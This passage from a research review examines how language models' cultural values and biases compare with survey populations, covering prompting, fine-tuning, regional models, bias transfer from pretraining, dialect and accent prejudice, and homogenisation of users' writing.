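| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking in the local language moved three of the four models' answers slightly away from those of the people who speak it. Naming the user's country moved the answers of every model except Qwen closer to those of that country's population, and the other two prompts did so for all four models. Tao and colleagues had found similar gains from country prompts in older OpenAI models, though not for every country.

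Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, but it tests cultural knowledge more than expressed values. Users are more likely to say where they are from than to ask for a prediction, and saying where they are from had a much smaller effect on GPT-5.4.

Even the best prompts left a large gap between the models' answers and the population's. GPT-5.4's average distance fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. It could not have reached zero, though, because the models gave one answer per question and people within a population disagree.

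Predictions improved most for countries whose values differ clearly from the models' defaults, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. They improved little for Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's got worse for all three. The models adjusted well on religion but poorly on trust in institutions. For example, GPT-5.4 overestimated trust in India and failed to predict the unusually high trust that people in China report. The models seem to reproduce the best-known contrasts between countries better than the subtler ones.

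### Training on more languages or on local conversations

Developers can change the training data instead of relying on prompts. In *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology*, Kim and Baek (2024) compared open models with survey answers from 55 countries. Yi, trained on large amounts of English and Chinese, matched non-Western countries much better than most of the other models. Llama 3, with more than 5% of its training data in languages other than English, matched Asian countries better than Llama 2.

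This fits the idea that multilingual text broadens a model's values, but the models differed in other ways too. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on two trillion. Phi-3, a small model trained partly on synthetic text, did better than a Llama 3 model twice its size, so the mix of languages cannot be the only factor. The prompts also named each country, so the newer models may know more about countries rather than express different values by default.

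Adding text from a culture does not reliably produce that culture's values. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, cite work by Choenni and colleagues in which further training on news and Bible text shifted models' values, but not consistently towards a chosen culture. Liu and colleagues instead had a large Llama model play both characters in everyday scenes set in five countries, such as a meeting in a Suzhou teahouse, and explain what each speaker intended. They then fine-tuned seven smaller models on these conversations and explanations.

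The researchers gave the models the profiles of 1,000 real survey respondents per country and compared the spread of the models' answers with the survey's. Six of the seven models moved closer to the survey. The gap, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, fell most for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.601 to 0.511. The largest Qwen model got slightly worse in English.

Training the same Llama model on conversations about mathematics lowered the divergence to 0.582, so about a fifth of the improvement may have been unrelated to culture. The rest may overstate what the models learned, because the role-play instructions described each culture using Hofstede's dimensions and the Inglehart–Welzel map, which is based on the World Values Survey. The conversations could therefore have taught the models a summary of the same survey that the researchers later used to test them.

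The conversations were all in English, yet they also improved answers to questions in Chinese, German, Japanese and Spanish. This is further evidence that what a model learns about a culture in one language can affect its answers in another.

The same data may not suit every model. *Beyond Training for Cultural Awareness* (2026) fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models on Arabic, Chinese and Japanese datasets and found that the dataset features linked to better cultural performance depended strongly on the model. Choosing examples with varied vocabulary and structure gave the most consistent results, while selecting for other features often made no difference or hurt performance.

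### Models built for one language or region

We might expect models designed for a particular language to represent its speakers best. Wedgwood and colleagues tested three: Jais 2 for Arabic, YandexGPT 5 Lite for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. The table shows how much each model improved when asked to predict how someone from the country would answer.

| Population | Regional model | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
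|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Jordan and Morocco | Jais 2: −0.022 | 0.114 | 0.036 | 0.121 | 0.088 |
| Russia | YandexGPT 5 Lite: 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.032 |
| India | Airavata: 0.031 | 0.093 | 0.032 | 0.108 | 0.042 |

No regional model beat any general model at prediction, though Airavata nearly matched Claude. Regional models did better with some other prompts. When asked to answer as a Russian, YandexGPT improved by 0.020, slightly more than GPT-5.4, Claude or Qwen.

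This comparison disadvantages the regional models in two ways. They are far smaller than the leading general models, so they may be worse at following instructions or predicting. The score also measures how far a prompt shifts a model's answers from its default ones. If Jais already gave answers typical of Egyptians with no country named, naming Egypt would improve them little. The results show that asking for a prediction improves the regional models' answers less, but not that their default values are further from those of local people.

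The tests of Falcon 3's American lean and of Indonesian stereotypes in South-East Asian models suggest that regional models differ in some defaults and associations. Neither shows whether a regional model would give an eldest child different advice about ageing parents.

### Closer agreement, less disagreement

Fine-tuning can also bring a model closer to survey answers by making it ignore differences between people. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They then had the models answer as other respondents, based on details such as each person's country, age, sex and education.

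After fine-tuning, every model agreed more with the real respondents, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But the models' answers for people from different countries also became much more alike. On a scale where 0 means identical answers, real people from different countries scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and below 11 afterwards.

That score compares people across countries, so it does not directly measure disagreement within one. The number of different options chosen per question is more informative, because a model that gives hardly more than one answer to each question can show little disagreement of any kind. The average was 3.61 for people, 2.1 to 2.7 for the original models, and 1.1 to 1.7 after fine-tuning.

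Both results can be true partly because of how researchers measure agreement. Suppose 60% of people in a country say that the eldest child should stay and 40% say that the child may leave, and nothing in a respondent's profile predicts which. A model that gives the two answers in the same proportions will match a randomly chosen respondent with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A model that always says "stay" will match with probability 0.6, so it scores higher even though it never gives the minority's answer.

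However, the fine-tuned models did not always choose the majority's answer. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models always answered "not very much". Always answering "somewhat" would have scored better on the study's measure.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning concentrates cultural information in a small part of the network. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons that were most active before fine-tuning were still among the most active afterwards. They do not present this as proof of the cause.

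They also tested only supervised fine-tuning on survey answers, so other kinds of cultural training may preserve more variety. Liu and colleagues compared the whole spread of answers, using a measure on which a model that always gave the same answer would have scored very badly. Most of their models improved, which suggests that a model can match a population more closely and still reflect its disagreements.

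### Should a model match the national majority?

One reason to match a model's answers to local values is that a model that ignores where its users live is not neutral, because it applies the values of a few countries to everyone else. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté treat closer agreement with a culture's values as the goal when a prompt asks for that culture's perspective, since that is what the user requested. They take no position on whether a model's values should change with the language alone, because adapting to local values makes a model less consistent. Wedgwood and colleagues also leave this open, and question whether the language a person speaks is any guide to their values.

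One argument against matching is that a majority can be wrong about a minority or hold different values from it. A gay user in a country where most people think homosexuality is never justifiable may need an assistant that doesn't repeat the majority's judgment. Training for better average agreement can also make a model worse for particular people. In Zhang and colleagues' study, fine-tuning reduced agreement with one Nigerian profile in every model family, in one case from 51.5 to 37.6 points.

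Rystrøm and colleagues recommend that models match the whole distribution of a population's values instead of a single answer. That makes sense for a model that simulates a survey, but it doesn't determine what an assistant should tell one person. Germans have no majority view on the duty to care for ageing parents, so if an assistant gave each answer as often as Germans do, the eldest child would get advice that depended on chance. The assistant could instead explain that Germans disagree and ask what this family expects of its children.

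## Does the skew reach applications and users?

A company that builds a writing aid or a tool for screening job applicants usually starts with a model another company has pretrained, then adapts it by fine-tuning it on examples of the task or by writing instructions in a prompt. A skew from the original training data could pass into the product, or the adaptation could override it.

### From a pretrained model to a task

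According to the bias transfer hypothesis, social biases that a model learns in pretraining lead to harmful behaviour after a developer fine-tunes it for a task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this on RoBERTa. In one task, the model learned to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. For each occupation, the researchers calculated

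bias = T(she) / T(he)

T is the share of biographies that the model labelled correctly, calculated separately for those that originally used "she" and those that originally used "he". The model correctly labelled surgeons described as "he" 1.3 times as often as those described as "she", which gives a score of about 0.77.

The researchers then altered the model before fine-tuning. They added random noise, used an algorithm to weaken its gender associations, or started from a network with no pretraining. Even without pretraining, the pattern of bias across occupations hardly changed, and its correlation with the pattern in the pretrained version was 0.93. In a second task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, the correlation was 0.64. The fine-tuning data explained much more of the bias than the pretrained model did.

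Pretraining still had some effect. When Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned an identity term such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data, the pattern of bias disappeared in the model without pretraining but barely changed in the pretrained one. Feng and colleagues' partisan copies of RoBERTa also made different mistakes after identical fine-tuning, so a political lean from pretraining can survive fine-tuning.

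These results come from classifiers that learned one task from a large set of labelled examples. Many developers now prompt a general model instead, without retraining it. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four open models on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations. For each occupation, they measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They did this first by having the model continue the text and then with multiple-choice prompts. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. In a separate test of other biases, the correlation was at least 0.69 for religion but as low as 0.42 for nationality, the category closest to culture.

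A high correlation means that the same occupations lean the same way, even if the bias shrinks. In the largest Llama model, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% with a plain multiple-choice prompt. An earlier study of gender bias, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024), found a strong correlation even when the prompt told the model to be fair or biased. Neither result shows that the corpus caused the bias, and Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about causes.

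Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, came closer to testing whether a model's biases come from pretraining or fine-tuning. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's. They then tested the fine-tuned models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models built from the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same data. But OLMo and T5 also differ in design, so the pretraining corpus may not explain the whole effect. The fine-tuning also used LoRA, which limits how much training can change a model.

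The most detailed evidence on current open models comes from Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. They examined more than 780 saved copies of models, using pairs of sentences such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, most of the preference for stereotypes appeared in the first 7% of pretraining, and later stages changed it little. The researchers also measured how strongly words go together in the corpus with pointwise mutual information:

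PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

P(a, b) is how often the two words occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are how often each occurs. The PMI is zero if the words appear together as often as chance would predict. Models tended to be more biased toward the stereotype where the corpus was more biased toward it.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to reduce bias during pretraining, but their results show that this is hard. They compared models trained on 25 different selections of data and found broadly similar biases. Removing Reddit made the gender results more neutral on both tests but moved the race results in opposite directions. Ten models that differed only in their random starting conditions varied by 3.9 percentage points on one test. That is as large as the gap Hanif and colleagues found between their Indonesian web and news corpora, which is another reason to suspect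 that chance contributed to it.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with the evidence that post-training gives models strong preferences between countries. The sentence pairs measure associations, which a model can keep while learning to give users different answers.

### Suggestions that change how people write

Few studies measure how a skewed model affects its users. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival or holiday. The fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned participants to write alone or with inline suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

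| Measure | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text without AI | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per text with AI | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from AI | 53% | 42% |

The suggestions saved Indians 35% of their time and Americans 30%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans benefited more, because Americans gained more speed per accepted suggestion. They calculate this by dividing a person's overall writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted. Someone who accepts six suggestions therefore scores half as high as someone who writes equally fast but accepts three. Since Indians accepted more suggestions, the measure would tend to make their benefit look smaller.

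The researchers also report that Indians edited suggestions in more of their texts (63.5% against 59.4%). They tested this difference on 100 random resamples of the same data, which exaggerates its certainty because drawing more resamples adds no participants. The gap is smaller than would be expected by chance, given the variation between the resamples.

The evidence about style is better. The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers and measured the cosine similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic. The average similarity rose from 0.48 when nobody used AI to 0.54 when everyone did. To find out which group's style had changed, they compared each country's AI-assisted texts with the other country's unassisted ones. With AI, Indians' writing moved 0.22 standard deviations towards the Americans' unassisted style, and Americans' writing moved 0.12 towards the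 Indians'. Texts also became more alike within each country, so part of the effect is that people who use the same tool write similarly.

A classifier correctly identified a writer's country from the text 90.6% of the time without AI suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the leave emails, where writers had little reason to mention Indian food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, so the suggestions affected more than the choice of topic. Grammar correction does not seem to explain the change, because Indians' error rates did not fall significantly.

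Some of the changes are visible in the texts. An Indian participant writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, while one writing with AI described lights, sweets and "joyous celebrations". GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. No Indian writing alone chose sushi, but it appeared in three of the AI-assisted texts. Among Indians, 54% chose an Indian public figure without AI and 44% did with it, though the groups were too small for the difference to mean much. Christmas was about equally common in both groups.

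This study measured an effect on users. The researchers assigned the tool at random, so the suggestions must have caused most of that effect. The study does not show why GPT-4o suggested pizza. The model switched to Indian suggestions when the text already gave an Indian context, so the problem was its default suggestions rather than a lack of knowledge. The tool's design also mattered, because it offered suggestions before the writer had typed enough to reveal that context.

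### Judging people by dialect or accent

A model can also treat people differently because of how they write, even if nobody mentions their background. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) compared texts in African American English with texts in standard American English. In one set, the two texts in each pair had the same meaning but differed in phrases such as "they be feelin too real" and "they feel too real". They asked 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, what the writer was like, and compared the probabilities of words such as "intelligent" and "lazy".

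The models associated African American English with traits that resembled the stereotypes of African Americans that white Americans reported in the 1930s, and the models' associations were even more negative on average. They also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In invented criminal trials where the only evidence was a short text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was described as having committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. Tests with Appalachian English and with misspelled text suggest that a general bias against nonstandard writing does not explain the results.

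Training on human feedback changed the models' answers about African Americans much more than their response to the dialect. The table shows how favourable the models' strongest associations were, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Prompt | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shows text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

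A developer who tested GPT-3.5 only by asking it about race would have concluded that post-training had fixed the problem. This fits Yahia and colleagues' finding that post-training leaves many associations in place. It also suggests that cultural surveys could miss a skew that affects how a model treats job applications.

Hofmann and colleagues measured the models' outputs in invented cases, not harm to actual applicants or defendants. They attribute the prejudice to web text, including text that mocks the dialect, but they did not test this by training models with and without such text. However, GPT-2 and RoBERTa showed the prejudice without any training on human feedback, so pretraining was enough to produce it. The newest model tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models may behave differently.

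Models that process speech directly can also respond to a speaker's accent. *VIBE* (2026) tested such models on two collections of recordings by people with different first languages. In the second, which had 24 speakers, accents affected the models' advice most (average bias score 8.25) and their reviews of candidates least (1.97). The models' rankings in the two collections correlated at 0.76, so the differences between models were fairly consistent. A company that checked only a model's candidate reviews could miss a larger problem in the model's advice.

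*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) suggests that users would find this kind of bias hard to notice. A separate model compared speech models' answers to people with six accents and rated them equally respectful in 88% of comparisons. One speech model's answers scored an average of 0.59 points lower on helpfulness for the Eastern European accent than for the southern British one. But when the judge had to choose the worst answer in each of 238 groups, it chose the one given to the Eastern European speaker 52 times. About 40 would be expected by chance, and the difference was not statistically significant.

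Both studies measured outputs, so the results do not show whether a model gave a less helpful answer because it associates an accent with a stereotype or because it misrecognized the speech. They also do not show whether pretraining caused either problem.

### Do stories from different traditions become alike?

In *Which India Survives Translation?*, Rathore (2026) tested whether models blur the differences between regional storytelling traditions. Claude and Gemini each wrote 27 new short texts in the style of the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil Sangam poetry, or Bengali folk tales. Rathore used software to compare these texts with English translations of 42 passages from the three traditions.

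The models' texts were closer to the tradition named in the prompt than to the other two. Rathore still sees partial homogenisation, because the average texts for different traditions had cosine similarities of 0.52 to 0.66. Averaging several texts tends to raise similarity by removing much of what is distinctive about each one, which may partly explain why these scores seem high for an epic about cattle raids and a collection of love and war poems. A useful baseline would be the similarity between averages of the original passages, calculated in the same way.

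Writing the prompts in a regional language appeared to make the stories much less authentic:

| Tradition | Similarity with English prompts | Similarity with prompts in a regional language |
|---|---|---|
| Rajasthani (Hindi prompts) | 0.730 | 0.468 |
| Tamil | 0.616 | 0.504 |
| Bengali | 0.665 | 0.393 |

This result is probably misleading. The software that measured similarity was trained mainly on English, and the original passages were in English translation. A faithful story in Bengali could score low only because the software handles Bengali poorly. Repeated names could also raise the scores for English prompts, since "Pabuji" and "Marwar" appear in both the prompts and the passages. Bengali readers could settle the question by judging the Bengali stories.

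Two larger studies that Rathore reviews provide better evidence. Rettberg and Wigers had one of OpenAI's smaller models write 11,800 stories for 236 nationalities. Nearly all had the same plot, in which the main character settles a minor local conflict by reconnecting with tradition. Bhagat and colleagues asked 108 people from 71 Indian regions to check 540 generated stories about Indian life, and 88% of the stories misrepresented something. When asked directly about the same customs in English, models answered correctly about 77% of the time, so the stories often got customs wrong that the models could describe correctly when asked. Because all this evidence concerns outputs, it shows that stories can be inaccurate or alike, but not that pretraining is the cause. Post-training on model-written stories could also teach a single plot.

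### What a name or an interest leads a model to assume

People often tell an assistant their name, and some products store it for later conversations. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, tested how this affects advice. They used 900 common first names from 30 countries and asked about food, clothes and traditions, with and without "My name is" and a name before the question. Another model judged whether each answer favoured a particular culture, which it did with 95% accuracy in a manual check. The researchers measured the effect with

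presumption = share of answers favouring the culture with a name − share without one

With a Korean or Russian name, the share of a Llama model's suggestions that matched the name's culture rose by roughly 40 to 50 percentage points. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names sometimes reduced the share, which suggests that the models had weaker associations with those names. Across four open models, names had the largest effect on advice about clothes. Without a name, the models most often favoured Japanese and Indian culture, another sign that their default is not always Western.

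Whether this harms anyone depends on the user. A Korean in Seoul might welcome Korean recipes, while a Korean adoptee in Minnesota might find them presumptuous. In the dilemma about ageing parents, a Nigerian name could lead a model to stress family duty to someone whose family has lived in London for three generations. The study did not ask users how they felt about the answers or test moral advice. Pawar and colleagues think the associations come from web text that links names to cultures, but they did not vary the training data.

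Stating an interest can also narrow the advice a user gets. For *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) collected 280 answers from a model to prompts such as "I like museums. Which city should I visit?" Southern European cities appeared in 49% of the answers, and Western European and East Asian cities each appeared in 41%. No answer mentioned a city in West, East or Central Africa. The model recommended South Asian cities mainly to people interested in spirituality. Every Northern European recommendation was London, so the model also left out other cities in rich regions.

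Asking for one city encourages a model to name the most obvious choice, and these answers may partly reflect where tourists already go. But the researchers found a similar imbalance when they had a model describe 50 cities. It wrote about art, buildings and other cultural subjects less often, and about the economy more often, for African cities than for European or American ones. One description called Nigeria's largest city its capital, but the largest city is Lagos and the capital is Abuja. Again, the researchers measured only the model's outputs and inferred that existing media had caused the pattern. A hotel owner in Lagos could lose business if many travellers followed such advice, but the study did not measure what travellers did.

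### When AI text returns to the web

People publish text written with AI, and crawlers can collect it for the next corpus. If AI narrows what people write, later models could learn from a narrower web. In the invented example about an ageing mother, the corpus split 60/40 between a care home and her child's house, and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raised the care-home share to 69%. Repeated training on such output could raise that share further.

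Suppose a fraction a of each new corpus comes from the previous model and the rest is new human writing with the original 60/40 split. If p is the care-home share in one corpus, the share in the next is

0.6(1 − a) + a · p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

The last fraction is the model's output at a temperature of 0.5. The table shows the care-home share after repeated rounds of training.

| AI share of each new corpus | After one round | After three rounds | Eventually |
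|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62% | 63% | 63% |
| 50% | 65% | 71% | 75% |
| 100% | 69% | 96% | 100% |

A steady supply of human writing limits the narrowing but does not prevent it. If the software sampled at a temperature of 1, the expected share would stay at 60%, although chance could still remove rare answers from a small sample. Developers can also filter out AI text or deliberately generate stories in which the mother moves in with her child.

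The calculation assumes that human writing stays the same, but Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt this. More than half of the text in the Indian participants' AI-assisted essays came from GPT-4o, so a crawler that collected these essays as Indian writing would also collect much of the model's style. The experiment did not track any texts onto the web or into a training corpus, so the effect on later models is an inference. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing how the same Indian websites described Diwali before and after writing assistants became common, then training otherwise identical models on the two sets of pages.
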